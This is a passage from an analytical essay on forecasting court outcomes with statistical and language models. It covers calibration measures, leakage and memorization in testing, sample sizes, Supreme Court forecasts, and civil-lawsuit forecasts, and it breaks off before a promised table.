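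The effect on calibration could be much larger than one point. In a judgment, "the employer failed to" often introduces a finding against the employer, but in a worker's complaint it introduces an allegation. Suppose a model learns from judgments that workers win 90% of the cases in which the phrase appears. On other judgments, its 90% forecasts come true 90% of the time. A law firm then gives it 100 complaints containing the phrase. The model gives each worker a 90% chance of winning, but only 50 win. The ECE is now 0.40 and the Brier score is 0.41, much worse than the 0.25 from giving every worker a 50% chance.

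Recent work tries to forecast from the information the parties have. In *Legal Fact Prediction* (2025), Liu and colleagues predict the facts that a court will find. Lera and colleagues forecast from the filings in US civil cases, but exclude the filing that records the outcome and anything else filed that day or later. When they compare a case with similar ones or calculate a judge's past win rate, they use only cases that ended before the new case began. They also train on the cases filed earliest and test on those filed latest.

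Lera and colleagues divide the cases by filing date, which probably still lets some later information into the training set. A slow training case may have ended after a test case began, so the model can learn from rulings that nobody could have read at that point. A developer can prevent this by training only on cases that ended before the first test forecast. The timing of each forecast matters too. A forecast can fairly use a filing that mentions a settlement is close once that filing arrives, but by then it is too late to help a plaintiff decide whether to sue.

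### Judgments a language model has already read

A language model's training data may contain a case's outcome even if the test text doesn't reveal it. Models are trained on huge amounts of public text, which can include the judgment itself, news reports and later rulings that cite it. Watson and colleagues warn of this risk but do not test for it. In their experiment, the language model prompted directly for outcomes scored 47 without examples and 54 with five examples, below the best simple models, so even if it had memorized some judgments, this did not give it an overall advantage.

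A badly calibrated model can look perfectly calibrated if it has memorized the outcomes of some test cases. Suppose it gives 100 plaintiffs an 80% chance of winning, and 80 of them win. If the model recognized 40 of the cases as wins, then only 40 of the other 60 plaintiffs won. In new cases, plaintiffs given an 80% chance would win about 67% of the time.

The simplest way to test whether a model remembers case outcomes is to give it only the name and number of a case and ask who won. If it beats the base rate by more than the names alone could explain, it is probably recalling outcomes. Another test is to change the names and dates, which should not affect a real forecast. A third is to reverse a decisive fact. A model that still predicts the actual outcome is probably relying on memory. None of these tests can prove that a model has no memory of a case, since a detail in the full file may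 trigger a memory that the name alone does not.

A more informative test compares the model's accuracy on cases decided before and after its training cutoff, the date at which its training text ends. A sudden drop at the cutoff suggests that the model was remembering outcomes, although the court may also have changed around that time. Comparing two models with different cutoffs helps to distinguish memory from a change in the court. Suppose one model's training text ends in 2024 and the other's in early 2026, and both forecast the same cases. The newer model is five points more accurate on cases decided in 2023, which both could have read about, and on cases decided in late 2026, which neither could. On cases decided in 2025, which only the newer model could have read about, it is 15 points more accurate. The extra ten points probably come from memory.

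The clean test uses only cases that courts decided after the model's training cutoff, because its training data cannot include those judgments. The researcher still has to block web searches that could find the ruling and check that the developer has not updated the model with newer text. The relevant date is when the outcome first became public, which may be before the written judgment. Recording the forecasts before the courts rule removes most of these doubts. But a new model may have only a few months of usable rulings.

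### How many cases a calibration test needs

Suppose a forecaster gives many plaintiffs an 80% chance, and a researcher wants to check that figure to within five percentage points. If the true chance is p, the share of wins in n independent cases varies around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). It falls within 1.96 standard deviations of p about 95% of the time. Setting that distance equal to the desired margin, d, gives

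n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/d²

With p = 0.8 and d = 0.05, the answer is 246 cases. The table gives the number for other forecasts and margins:

| Stated chance | Within 10 points | Within 5 points | Within 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97 | 385 | 2,401 |
| 80% | 62 | 246 | 1,537 |
| 90% | 35 | 139 | 865 |

These numbers are for a single group of forecasts, such as those close to 80%. If one forecast in ten falls in that group, the researcher needs about 2,460 decided cases to get 246 in it. Courts decided only 1.3% of the New York City injury and property claims, so reaching 2,460 decided cases there would take about 189,000 finished cases.

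The ECE has a further problem in small samples, because chance errors raise it. A group whose plaintiffs win slightly too often adds to the score, and so does a group whose plaintiffs win slightly too rarely. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will therefore almost never score zero. For N cases in K equal groups, the expected score is roughly

Expected ECE ≈ 0.8 × √(p(1 − p)) × √(K/N)

The 0.8 is the average distance from the mean in a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. If p varies between groups, the middle term is averaged across them.

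Stiglitz reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.09 for a model tested on 56 Supreme Court cases in three groups. If the groups were equal in size and the forecasts were 55%, 75% and 85%, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an ECE of about 0.08 on average, and 0.09 or worse about a third of the time. A forecaster who was ten points off in every group would average about 0.12, and 56 cases are too few to tell the two forecasters apart.

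Changing the number of groups does not solve this. With ten groups instead of three, the perfect forecaster's expected score rises to nearly 0.15. With a single group, chance adds less to the score, but forecasts that are too high can cancel out others that are too low. With three groups, the researcher would need nearly 900 cases to bring the perfect forecaster's expected score down to 0.02.

A published ECE is easier to interpret beside the ECE that perfectly calibrated forecasts would get by chance. A computer can estimate this by simulating thousands of sets of outcomes from the stated probabilities and calculating the ECE for each. If the published ECE is higher than 95% of the simulated ones, the forecasts are probably miscalibrated. If it isn't, the forecasts may be calibrated, or the sample may be too small to show the error.

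### Nine votes in one case

Researchers can get a larger sample by counting each judge's vote, but judges in the same case hear the same arguments and apply the same law. One error in a model's analysis of a case may therefore make most of its vote forecasts wrong. In the Supreme Court term that began in October 2024, the justices were unanimous in 23 of the 54 cases that Stiglitz sorts by vote margin.

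If each case has m votes and the forecast errors within a case have a correlation of ρ, then n votes contain about as much information as

n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent votes. Stiglitz's test has 501 votes, about nine per case. If ρ is zero, they count as 501 independent votes. If ρ is 1, they count as only 56, one for each case. The pattern of agreement among the justices that term implies a correlation of roughly 0.4, which would make the 501 votes worth about 120 independent ones. The correlation between the model's errors could be higher or lower, because the model may have foreseen some of the agreement.

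Repeated forecasts in one lawsuit raise the same problem. Lera and colleagues tested their model on 143,444 documents from 20,545 cases, or about seven per case. If the model gives a plaintiff an 80% chance after each of seven filings and she loses, that one loss counts as seven misses. Counting documents also gives more weight to long cases, which Lera and colleagues found harder to predict. A researcher can avoid both problems by scoring one forecast per case at a fixed stage, such as the complaint.

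Separate lawsuits can also be linked. If 100 patients sue over the same drug and a judge excludes the only expert who says the drug caused their injuries, all 100 may lose. A forecaster who gave each patient an 80% chance of winning has made one large mistake, and a test that treats the cases as independent will exaggerate how much that mistake reveals about her other forecasts.

### When the court changes

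A model can be well calibrated on a large, clean test and lose its calibration the following year, for example because the judges have changed. Suppose three judges decide a case by majority, and their chances of voting for the plaintiff are 80%, 50% and 20%. If they vote independently, the plaintiff has a 50% chance of winning. Replacing the middle judge with one who has an 80% chance of supporting her raises that to 70%, even though her case is the same. Models can depend heavily on who the judges are. When Medvedeva's group gave a model only the surnames of the judges at the European Court of Human Rights, it was right 65% of the time on average. Those judges serve a single nine-year term, so the names in old cases gradually become useless for forecasting new ones.

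A new legal rule can lead the same judges to decide the same facts differently. Medvedeva and colleagues suggest that later European cases were harder to predict because of social change and new interpretations of the law. Stiglitz gives reproductive rights as an example of a settled area of law that can become unsettled. He also points out that a new justice can change how colleagues vote and what their questions at a hearing mean, so updating a model may take more than replacing one name in its data.

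The mix of cases can change even if the law does not. Such changes may explain more than half of the fall in plaintiffs' federal win rate after 1985. A model with a separate win rate for each type of claim can stay calibrated when the mix changes, but not when a new rule changes the win rate within a type.

Researchers often divide their cases into training and test sets at random, which hides these changes. Suppose a court hears 1,000 similar cases a year for five years. Plaintiffs win 60% of them in the first four years and 40% in the fifth, after a new ruling, for an average of 56%. A random split puts about the same mix of years into both sets, so a model that learns the 56% average will have an ECE close to zero. If the researcher instead trains the model on the first four years and tests it on the fifth, it forecasts a 60% chance of a plaintiff win in every case, and its ECE is 0.20,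 which is the error clients would have faced if they had used the model that year.

Giving the model each case's year makes the random test look even better, because the model can learn from some fifth-year cases that plaintiffs now win 40% of the time and apply that rate to the rest. Stiglitz gives this kind of leak as a reason for keeping an entire Supreme Court term out of training. Cases in the same term share influences such as the public mood and relations among the justices, and a random split would let the model learn about those influences from the outcomes of other cases in that term.

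A model can also lose accuracy when it is used in a different place. When Lera and colleagues trained their model on some states and tested it on others, accuracy fell from 61% to 54%. They do not report calibration for that test, so we don't know whether it also got worse. We also don't know whether calibration got worse on the later European cases, where accuracy fell too.

One test year also provides limited evidence about later years, because all its cases share that year's judges and political climate. A rolling test gives more information: the researcher trains the model on cases up to 2020 and tests it on 2021, then trains it on cases up to 2021 and tests it on 2022, and so on. If the ECE is low in most years but jumps after a new appointment or a major ruling, users know to be careful after such events. A language model cannot be tested cleanly in this way on years before its training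 cutoff.

People using a model may be slow to notice that its forecasts are no longer well calibrated. Suppose plaintiffs whom the model gives an 80% chance begin to win only 70% of the time. A test at the usual 5% significance level would need about 137 new cases from that group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. If the court decides 30 such cases a year, collecting them would take more than four years, and the judges or the law may change again in the meantime.

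## Forecasts of the US Supreme Court

Researchers have studied forecasts of the US Supreme Court more than forecasts of any other court, partly because forecasts of its decisions are easy to check. The Court publishes how each justice voted, and a public database describes its decisions since 1791. Almost every case it agrees to hear ends in a ruling, so few outcomes are missing.

But results from this court may not carry over to others, because it chooses its cases. A party that lost in a lower court must ask the justices to hear the dispute, and they agree to about 1% of these requests (Feldman 2025, *Predicting Supreme Court Certiorari Grants*). They tend to pick cases in which they suspect the lower court was wrong. According to Ballotpedia's *Supreme Court cases, October term 2024-2025*, the justices reversed the lower court in 71% of 1,250 decisions between 2007 and June 2025. In the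 term that Stiglitz used as a test, which began in October 2024, the reversal rate was 73% (41 of 56 cases).

The reversal rate has not always been so high. *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2016) covers about 28,000 cases from 1816 to 2015, of which only 40% ended in a reversal. Congress gave the Court most of its control over its docket in 1925, which probably explains part of the change. A forecaster who took the base rate from the full two centuries would badly underestimate a modern petitioner's chances.

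Supreme Court cases are harder to forecast than trial court cases in some ways, because many of them set one valid precedent or legal principle against another, and the justices can change the law as well as apply it. On the other hand, the same nine people decide nearly every case, and a forecaster can study years of their votes, while a plaintiff about to file in a trial court may not know which judge she will get.

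### Experts, statistical models and a crowd

For the term that began in October 2002, Theodore Ruger and colleagues ran a contest between legal experts and a statistical model. The model used decision trees, which reach a forecast through a series of simple questions. It used six facts about each case, including the issue, the lower court it came from, and whether that court's ruling was liberal or conservative. The experts were 71 law professors and 12 appellate lawyers, who each forecast only cases in their own field. All forecasts were due before oral argument, when the justices question the lawyers.

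As Stiglitz recounts, the model and the experts each predicted about two-thirds of the justices' votes correctly, but the model predicted the winner in 75% of cases and the experts in 59%. Taking the majority forecast of the experts on each case raised their score to 66%. Forecasters who are equally accurate on votes can differ widely on case outcomes because one or two justices often decide who wins. Feldman (2026), in *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?*, notes that a model can get most of the votes in a case right and still miss the outcome if its errors include the pivotal justices.

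Ruger's model worked only for the nine justices who sat together at the time. Katz and colleagues wanted a model that could handle new justices, so they used a random forest, which averages the forecasts of many decision trees, each grown on a different random part of the data. For each term from 1816 to 2015, they trained it only on earlier terms. It correctly predicted 70.2% of case outcomes and 71.9% of justices' votes. Always predicting that the Court would affirm the lower court would have been right in 60% of cases, though nobody in 1816 could have known that affirming would be the more common outcome.

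One input to Katz and colleagues' model was the time between argument and decision. The Court's quickest decisions are nearly all unanimous, so the delay helps predict the result. Katz and colleagues argue that using it is fair because a forecaster can update the forecast as the weeks go by. That is true of a forecast made the day before the ruling, but not of one made on the day of argument, when nobody knows how long the Court will take. When Stiglitz reran their method on the 2024 term, it got 75% of cases right with all its inputs and 73% with only those known at the time of argument.

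People have done better since they gained access to more information. In 2009 the law professor Josh Blackman launched FantasySCOTUS, an online league in which players predict each justice's vote. *Crowdsourcing Accurately and Robustly Predicts Supreme Court Decisions*, by Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, draws on more than 600,000 predictions by over 7,000 players. Players can listen to the argument, read the press and wait until shortly before the ruling to make their final predictions. As a group, they correctly predicted 76% of 55 cases in the 2024 term, down from 83% a year earlier, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Congratulations To Kirill Muzyka, Chief Justice of FantasySCOTUS for OT 2024* (2025). Blackman writes in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Alito* that interest in the league has faded and that AI systems now forecast far better than the algorithm he helped to build.

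Stiglitz compares these methods with his own on the 2024 term:

| Forecaster | Votes right | Cases right |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict reversal | 65% | 73% |
| Ruger's method, adapted and rerun | 68% | 72% |
| Katz's method, facts known at argument | 68% | 73% |
| Katz's method, all facts | 68% | 75% |
| FantasySCOTUS crowd | 81% | 76% |
| Stiglitz's model | 74% | 82% |

The older methods scored a little above the simple rule on votes but hardly differed from it on cases.

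### How Stiglitz's model makes a forecast

The model starts from the lower court's decision, the briefs from the parties and outside groups, and the transcript of the oral argument. Full briefs contain much that has no bearing on the result, and a model can learn false patterns from it. Stiglitz therefore has other language models first extract the useful parts, including the legal questions, the consequences of adopting one rule over another, how often each justice questioned each side and in what tone, and who interrupted whom. He leaves out press commentary and the date of the decision, so each forecast uses only what was available when the argument ended.

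He then fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an openly available language model, by training it further on the justices' votes in the terms from 2010 to 2023. Including the test term, the data cover only about 1,000 decisions and 9,000 votes. Training took a few hours on a single chip. The quality of the data mattered more than the exact settings, and correcting some badly formatted training data in an early version raised accuracy by two to four percentage points.

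The model estimates the probability that each justice in a case will vote to reverse. Stiglitz runs every forecast several times with random parts of the network switched off and averages the results. To turn the nine vote probabilities into one probability for the case, he simulates the vote 10,000 times and counts how often a majority favors reversal.

The case forecast depends heavily on how correlated the justices' votes are. Suppose each of the nine has a 70% chance of voting to reverse. If they vote independently, the chance of a majority for reversal is 90%. If they always vote the same way, it is 70%. A model can therefore have perfectly calibrated vote forecasts but badly calibrated case forecasts. To account for this, the simulation adds a random shock that pushes all nine votes in the same direction. Stiglitz sets the shock's strength using separate validation data.

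### Five cases better than always predicting reversal

The test had only 56 cases, so each one changes the accuracy by almost two percentage points. The model predicted 46 cases correctly (82%), while always predicting reversal would have been correct in 41. The two differ only in the nine cases where the model predicted that the Court would affirm. It was right in seven of them and wrong in two, a net gain of five.

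That record clearly shows that the model can tell some affirmances from reversals, which is called discrimination. Nine cases picked at random from the 56 would include at least seven affirmances less than once in a thousand tries. The model's advantage in accuracy is much less certain. If each of its nine predictions of affirmance had only a 50% chance of being right, it would still have got seven or more right about 9% of the time.

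The model's lead over the crowd is smaller still. At its rate of 76%, the crowd would have been right in about 43 of the 56 cases, three fewer than the model. In the 54 cases that Stiglitz breaks down by how the justices divided, the model was right in 44 and the crowd in 42. The crowd's score fell by seven points from one term to the next, which is more than the model's lead. On individual votes, the crowd was ahead by seven points, or about 35 votes out of 500. The evidence that people forecast votes better is therefore stronger than the evidence that the model forecast cases better. However, the players had more information, since they could wait for weeks after the argument before settling on a forecast.

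In eight of its ten errors, the model forecast a reversal and the Court affirmed. Stiglitz reports that the model missed five of the six unanimous affirmances, including the ruling that upheld the law against TikTok. (His breakdown by vote margin shows only three errors in all 23 unanimous cases, so one of the two counts must be wrong.) He thinks these cases offered few clues to the outcome, so the model relied on the base rate.

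Unanimous cases can be hard to forecast because many of them depend on technical questions about which the justices have no strong views in advance. The Court decides others on a point that nobody expected to matter, such as whether the lower court had jurisdiction. Kirill Muzyka, who won the FantasySCOTUS league that term, also finds technical cases about the wording of statutes harder to forecast than famous constitutional ones. The famous ones often split the Court along well-known ideological lines. The model correctly forecast 90% of the cases decided in June, when the Court tends to issue its most controversial rulings. General-purpose chatbots seem to rely too heavily on ideology. *Predicting the Court*, which tested four of them on the 2025 term, found that they predicted too many ideologically divided decisions.

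When the model predicted reversal and the Court affirmed, the forecast may still have been a good one. The list of missed cases doesn't show whether the model gave reversal a 55% or a 95% chance. If it was 55%, a party defending the lower court's ruling would still have learned something useful from the 45% chance that the ruling would be upheld.

The test is fairly well protected against leakage. Llama 3.1 came out in July 2024, before the test term began, so its training data could not have included the rulings. However, the language models that extracted the facts could have introduced leakage. If any of them had been trained on news of a decision, it might have summarized the case in a way that favored the winning side.

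Forecasts recorded before the rulings would remove this doubt, and Stiglitz has been posting them on a public research log for the 2025 term. The Court decided 57 argued cases by written opinion in that term, according to Supreme Court Report's *October Term 2025*. If the model again got seven of nine predictions of affirmance right in another term of that size, its record over two terms would be 14 out of 18, and coin tosses would do that well less than 2% of the time.

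### What oral argument adds

To measure the value of oral argument, Stiglitz trained a second version of the model without any information from it. This version predicted 70% of votes correctly, compared with 74% for the full model. It predicted 40 cases correctly (71%), compared with 46 (82%) for the full model and 41 for always predicting reversal. Information from oral argument helped mainly with affirmances. The full model correctly predicted seven of the 15, and the reduced version predicted three.

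The gain from oral argument varied widely between justices. Accuracy rose by ten points or more for Justices Sotomayor, Jackson and Gorsuch. Without the argument, the model got Gorsuch's vote right only about 55% of the time. Accuracy barely changed for Justices Alito, Thomas, Barrett and Kavanaugh. Some justices may reveal more than others through their questions. Muzyka listens for friendly questions because, in his experience, justices may press both sides but rarely help the side they will vote against.

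The justices' questions at oral argument can also mislead. After the argument in *Chatrie v. United States*, a case about police access to phone location records, the Associated Press reported that the Court seemed inclined to allow the practice. Feldman recounts that the Court later ruled 6–3 that obtaining the records was a search, a result one account called "somewhat surprising".

The 82% is of limited use to a client because the forecast comes so late. By oral argument, the parties have already paid for the briefs and preparation, and most of the savings from a settlement are gone. A party that wanted an earlier forecast would have had to use something like the reduced model, which picked winners no better than the base rate.

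### Were the probabilities calibrated?

Stiglitz compares the model's Brier score on votes with that of a forecaster who is always certain of reversal. Giving every vote or case the base rate is a tougher benchmark:

| | Votes | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Number of forecasts | 501 | 56 |
| Share for reversal | 65% | 73% |
| Brier score, always certain of reversal | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| Brier score, base rate every time | 0.23 | 0.20 |
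| Brier score, Stiglitz's model | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| ECE, Stiglitz's model | 0.058 | 0.09 |

On votes, the model's score is about half the certain forecaster's, but only a quarter lower than the base rate's. On cases, it is about 18% lower than the base rate's. Stiglitz takes the model's small drop from 0.17 on votes to 0.16 on cases as a sign that the case forecasts were slightly closer to the outcomes. However, the base rate's score also drops, from 0.23 to 0.20, because reversals were more common among cases than among votes. Relative to the base rate, the model did better on votes.

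Using the 71% rate from Ballotpedia's longer record as the forecast for every case, instead of the test term's own rate, would also have produced a Brier score of 0.20.

The vote forecasts look well calibrated. With ten equal groups and 501 independent votes, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an ECE of roughly 0.05 through chance alone, and the model's was 0.058. Its ECE for case forecasts, 0.09, is also within the range of chance for 56 cases, but other numbers in the paper suggest that these forecasts were too cautious.

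Its forecasts of reversal averaged about 65%, while the Court reversed 73% of the time. The ECE can never be smaller than the gap between the average forecast and the overall frequency, so these eight points account for nearly all of the 0.09. The Brier score points the same way. Stiglitz finds that the case probabilities fit a bell curve with a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.15. If such forecasts were perfectly calibrated, their expected Brier score would be the average of f(1 − f), where f is the forecast:

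0.65 × 0.35 − 0.15² ≈ 0.205

The actual score was 0.16, so the model did better than its probabilities implied. A difference that large would arise by chance only a few percent of the time. The calculation is approximate, but it suggests that the model should have assigned a higher probability to many of the cases it gave a 65% chance of reversal.

Stiglitz also reports, as evidence of the model's self-knowledge, that it was right whenever it was at least 75% confident. The same bell curve puts the number of such cases at about 14, with an average confidence of around 84%. A calibrated forecaster should get about two of them wrong, and would get all 14 right roughly one time in eleven. The perfect record is a good sign for discrimination but weak evidence of calibration. If it continued over many more cases, it would show that the model's probabilities were too low.

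The model may have underestimated reversals because of how it turned vote probabilities into case probabilities. The justices cast 65% of their votes for reversal but reversed in 73% of cases, because majority voting magnifies a general leaning. The model's average probability of reversal in a case was only 65%. If the shared shock in the simulation was too strong, it would have kept the case probabilities too close to the vote probabilities, as in the example of nine justices at 70%. Another term of forecasts could show whether the gap persists. If it does, a developer could correct it without retraining the model.

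### Do middling probabilities mean close cases?

Stiglitz uses the forecasts to test the Priest-Klein idea that parties settle the clear disputes and leave the close ones to the courts. Earlier tests looked at how often plaintiffs won. He points out that a 50% win rate could come from cases that were all toss-ups, or from a mixture of certain winners and certain losers. The theory depends on each side's chance of winning before the ruling, which a calibrated model seems to provide. In the 2024 term, most of the model's probabilities were somewhat above 50%, and few were close to 0% or 100%. He concludes that the results largely support the theory, with a shift toward reversal because of how the justices choose their cases.

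Good calibration does not show that the cases themselves were uncertain. Suppose a model gives each of 100 petitioners a 65% chance of winning, and 65 of them win. The model is perfectly calibrated on these cases. Every case may have been truly uncertain, or 65 petitioners may have been bound to win and 35 bound to lose, with every lawyer involved knowing which were which and the model unable to distinguish them.

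The possible error can be calculated. Let q be the chance of reversal given everything the parties know, and let f be the model's forecast. If the model is calibrated and the parties know everything it knows, then

Var(q) = Var(f) + the average variance of q among cases with the same f

Var stands for variance, the square of the standard deviation. The second term on the right is the variance due to information the parties have and the model lacks. It can't be negative, so the true chances are always at least as spread out as the forecasts. With the figures from the 2024 term, Var(f) is 0.15², or 0.0225. Var(q) would be largest if every case were certain to go one way or the other, when it would equal 0.65 × 0.35, or 0.2275. The standard deviation of the true chances could therefore be anything from 15 to 48 percentage points. The low end fits the theory, and the high end would mean there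 were no close cases.

In the experiment with oral argument, for example, both versions of the model forecast the same 56 cases, but the version with the transcripts separated affirmances from reversals much better. A reader who had seen only the forecasts made without them would have thought some cases were close when the model just lacked information. The version with the transcripts presumably misses things too, and if it was underconfident, its probabilities were clustered more tightly in the middle than its information justified.

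The comparison can also fail in the other direction. The theory is about the time when the parties had to decide whether to settle, but the model's probabilities describe the case after oral argument, which comes long after that. A case that looks clear after the justices' questions may have looked open when the parties were deciding.

Even if the cases were close, the parties' settlements might not be the reason. The justices turn away about 99% of the requests they receive, and they have little reason to hear an appeal that is certain to fail. That alone would remove most such appeals from the docket. Stiglitz allows that the justices' choice of cases may add reversals, but it could also produce the closeness that he attributes to the parties.

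For a better test, he suggests building a model that uses only information available in every federal appeal, then comparing its forecasts for disputes that reached the Supreme Court with its forecasts for disputes that ended earlier. This would measure both groups the same way, but the Supreme Court never ruled on the second group, so nobody could check whether the model's forecasts for it were calibrated.

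## Forecasts of ordinary civil lawsuits

Ordinary lawsuits are much more likely to settle than Supreme Court cases, and the parties need a forecast while the case is still under way. Lera and colleagues tested such forecasts on 102,721 cases from 1996 to 2022, drawn at random from court records. The cases contain 835,190 documents, about eight per case, and cover seven areas of law, including contract, employment, bankruptcy and tort (claims for injuries and other wrongs).

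### A new forecast at every filing

Each time a party or the court files a document, the model gives three probabilities that add up to 100%: that the plaintiff wins, that the plaintiff loses, and that the case settles. It uses only what is on the record at that point.

A language model first reads each document and answers a fixed set of questions about the parties, the damages claimed, any rulings so far and similar matters. It also writes a summary of up to 500 characters. Another program converts the summary and the full text into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that lie close together when two texts have similar content. The system uses these to find the 10, 50 and 1,000 most similar cases that had already ended, and calculates how often plaintiffs won them. It also adds the past results of the judge and the law firms. All 98 inputs then go into gradient-boosted decision trees,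 a method that builds hundreds of small trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

The model was right for 61% of test documents, compared with 45% for always answering "settlement". The five most useful inputs were all plaintiffs' win rates in similar earlier cases. Knowing the judges and law firms added little once the model had the rest of the record. The text of the filings also helped only modestly, since a model with just the basic facts, such as the area of law and the type of parties, was right 58% of the time. The full model discriminated fairly well between cases, with an AUC of 0.81 for plaintiff wins, 0.79 for losses and 0.74 for settlements.

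The model rarely predicted a plaintiff win. Those predictions were right 77% of the time, but they covered only 40% of the documents from cases that plaintiffs won. The model predicted settlement for about two-thirds of all documents, although only 45% came from settled cases. Its probabilities could still have been well calibrated. A forecast of 40% settlement, 30% win and 30% loss always counts as a prediction of settlement, even though only about 40% of such cases would settle if the model were calibrated.

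### Are the forecasts calibrated?

Lera and colleagues describe their forecasts as calibrated, and their best evidence comes from the most confident forecasts. Plaintiffs won 97% of the time when the model gave them more than a 90% chance of winning, and lost 95% of the time when it gave them more than a 90% chance of losing. About one document in twenty received a forecast this confident.

These results show good calibration at the top of the scale. Forecasts between 90% and 100% came true 97% of the time, so on average they were at most seven points too low or three points too high. But these forecasts cover only 5% of the documents, so they add at most about 0.004 to the ECE, and the rest comes from the other 95%.

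The paper includes a chart that works as a reliability diagram only where the predicted probability of a plaintiff win is above 50%. It groups documents by that probability, but its bars show how often the most likely of the three outcomes was correct. Above 50%, the most likely outcome is always a plaintiff win, so the bars show how often plaintiffs won. Below 50%, the most likely outcome is often a loss or a settlement, so the bar for cases given a 20% chance of a plaintiff win doesn't show whether plaintiffs won 20% of them. Lera and colleagues report no Brier score or ECE, and no calibration curve for losses or settlements.

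They also count documents rather than cases, which can distort the result itself. For example, a model might give the plaintiff more than a 90% chance at some point in each of 100 lawsuits. In 80 of them, it does so after each of eight filings, and the plaintiff wins. In the other 20, it does so after only one filing, and the plaintiff loses. The model is then right for 640 of 660 documents, or 97%, but for only 80% of the cases. Counting documents could also understate the model's accuracy.

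Many confident forecasts may also come late in a case. The model's inputs include rulings on motions to dismiss and for summary judgment, which Lera and colleagues keep because a litigator would use them too. They remove the document that ends the case, but only if it leaves nothing more for the court to do. A ruling that the defendant is liable, with damages still to be decided, would stay in the record and make every later forecast easy. The paper doesn't show how many confident forecasts came early enough to help a plaintiff decide whether to sue.

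The model's 97% is hard to compare with the record of lawyers, though Lera and colleagues contrast the two. The most confident litigators in the US survey met their goals only 70% of the time, but they were predicting months before trial whether they would reach their own goals. A fair comparison would have lawyers and the model forecast the same event in the same cases on the same day.

### Measuring uncertainty with entropy

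Three probabilities are awkward to compare across cases, so Lera and colleagues reduce them to one number, the entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of outcome i, and ln is the natural logarithm. Entropy is zero when the model is certain of one outcome and reaches its maximum, about 1.10, when all three are equally likely. For a forecast of 70% settlement, 20% loss and 10% win,

H = 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.2 × 1.609 + 0.1 × 2.303 ≈ 0.80

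The average forecast in the test was slightly less certain than this, with an entropy of around 0.83. Forecasting the sample's overall shares for every case (44% loss, 34% settlement and 22% win) would give an entropy of 1.06.

Entropy measures how confident a forecast is, not whether it is right. But the average entropy and the accuracy together limit how overconfident the model can have been. For any given top probability, entropy is highest when the other two outcomes are equally likely. A forecast of 69%, 15.5% and 15.5% has an entropy of 0.83, so the model's average entropy was too high for its top probabilities to have averaged more than 69%. The top outcome occurred for 61% of documents, so the model was overconfident in it by at most about eight percentage points on average, although larger errors in opposite directions could still cancel out.

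### Which cases are hard to forecast

Lera and colleagues call entropy "case complexity" and compare it across areas of law, with bankruptcy as the reference point:

| Area of law | Entropy compared with bankruptcy (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Tort | −0.69 |
| Contract | −0.07 (could be chance) |
| Employment | +0.03 (could be chance) |
| Business and corporate | +0.27 |
| Intellectual property | +0.33 |
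| Property and real estate | +0.37 |

The comparison holds the court system, the type of parties and several other features constant. Cases with a company on either side were harder to forecast than those with individuals or government bodies, and federal cases were harder than state ones. Together, these features explain 35% of the variation in entropy.

Waldfogel, by contrast, found injury cases the hardest to predict. Both findings can be true, because he inferred how uncertain the parties were in cases that reached trial, while Lera and colleagues measure a model's uncertainty about all filed cases, including those that settle. A model could give confident forecasts for tort cases because they tend to settle, even if it couldn't predict who would win at trial.

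More information seems to help mainly in clear cases. Lera and colleagues sorted the test documents into fifteen equal groups by entropy and compared the full model with the one given only basic facts. In the clearest group, the two models picked different outcomes for 3% of documents. Where they disagreed, the full model was right 90% of the time and the basic model 2%. In the most uncertain group, they disagreed on 45% of documents, and the basic model was right slightly more often.

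Part of this pattern comes from how the researchers sorted the cases. They used the full model's entropy, so some cases are in the clear group because the extra information made them clear. A calibrated model that gives an outcome a 90% probability should be right about 90% of the time, including when a less informed model predicts a different outcome. Sorting the cases by the basic model's entropy would be a better test of whether extra information can resolve a case that looked uncertain without it.

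Forecasts don't become more certain as the filings accumulate. Across all documents, entropy rises from about 0.77 for the earliest to 0.88 for the latest, and an earlier version of the paper presented this as a sign that litigation can add to uncertainty. In the October 2026 version, which compares cases of the same final length, the rise disappears. It appeared in the overall figures because easy cases end early, while cases that will last long are already harder to forecast at their first filing. Forecasts may not sharpen within a case because the public record may never resolve what the parties are really fighting about. The model may also miss new information, since it combines the text of all the filings so far and compresses it into eight numbers, which could easily obscure one decisive document.

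Settlement was most common at low to intermediate levels of uncertainty (entropy). More than half of the documents in that range came from cases that settled, compared with about a quarter of the clearest documents and about a third of the most uncertain. Lera and colleagues suggest that clear cases often end in court because nobody contests them. A defendant who is sure to lose may not respond, and a judge may dismiss a hopeless claim. In the most uncertain cases, the two sides may disagree too much to settle, as in the Priest-Klein model.

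They add that the entropy measure produces some of this curve. Nearly all very confident forecasts are of a win or a loss, so few of those cases should settle. At maximum entropy, the forecast probability of settlement is one-third, and about a third of those cases settled. The top end of the curve is therefore slight evidence of calibration, but a poor test of why people settle.

### Unclear law or missing facts

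A forecast close to one-third for each outcome can mean that the law leaves the result open or that the model lacks information. In the earlier version of their paper, Lera and colleagues concluded that some outcomes are inherently less determinate. In the October version, they say their data can't separate the two explanations, and they treat the measured predictability as a lower bound because a forecaster with more information could do better.

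Missing facts probably matter a great deal. The model doesn't read exhibits, which contain much of the evidence, and it has no information about private negotiations or how a witness will come across. Extra filings didn't help in hard cases, but that is weak evidence that the law was unclear, because the filings may all lack the same facts. In the Supreme Court study, a new kind of information (the oral argument) did help.

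The reason a forecast is uncertain matters to a client. If the model hasn't seen a key email, a lawyer who has seen it can make a better forecast. But if judges disagree about what the law requires, reading the file more closely won't remove the uncertainty. A researcher could begin to separate these two causes by giving lawyers the full evidence in cases where the model's forecast was uncertain and checking whether their forecasts are more accurate than the model's.

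### Settlements recorded as losses

Lera and colleagues use a language model to record, from each court document, whether it ends the case and who prevailed. At least 60% of the documents that end a case must agree on the outcome. Private settlements that appear on the docket only as dismissals therefore count as plaintiff losses. The researchers say this is why their settlement rate is only about half the usual estimate.

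The table shows what the sample would look like if some of the recorded losses were really settlements:

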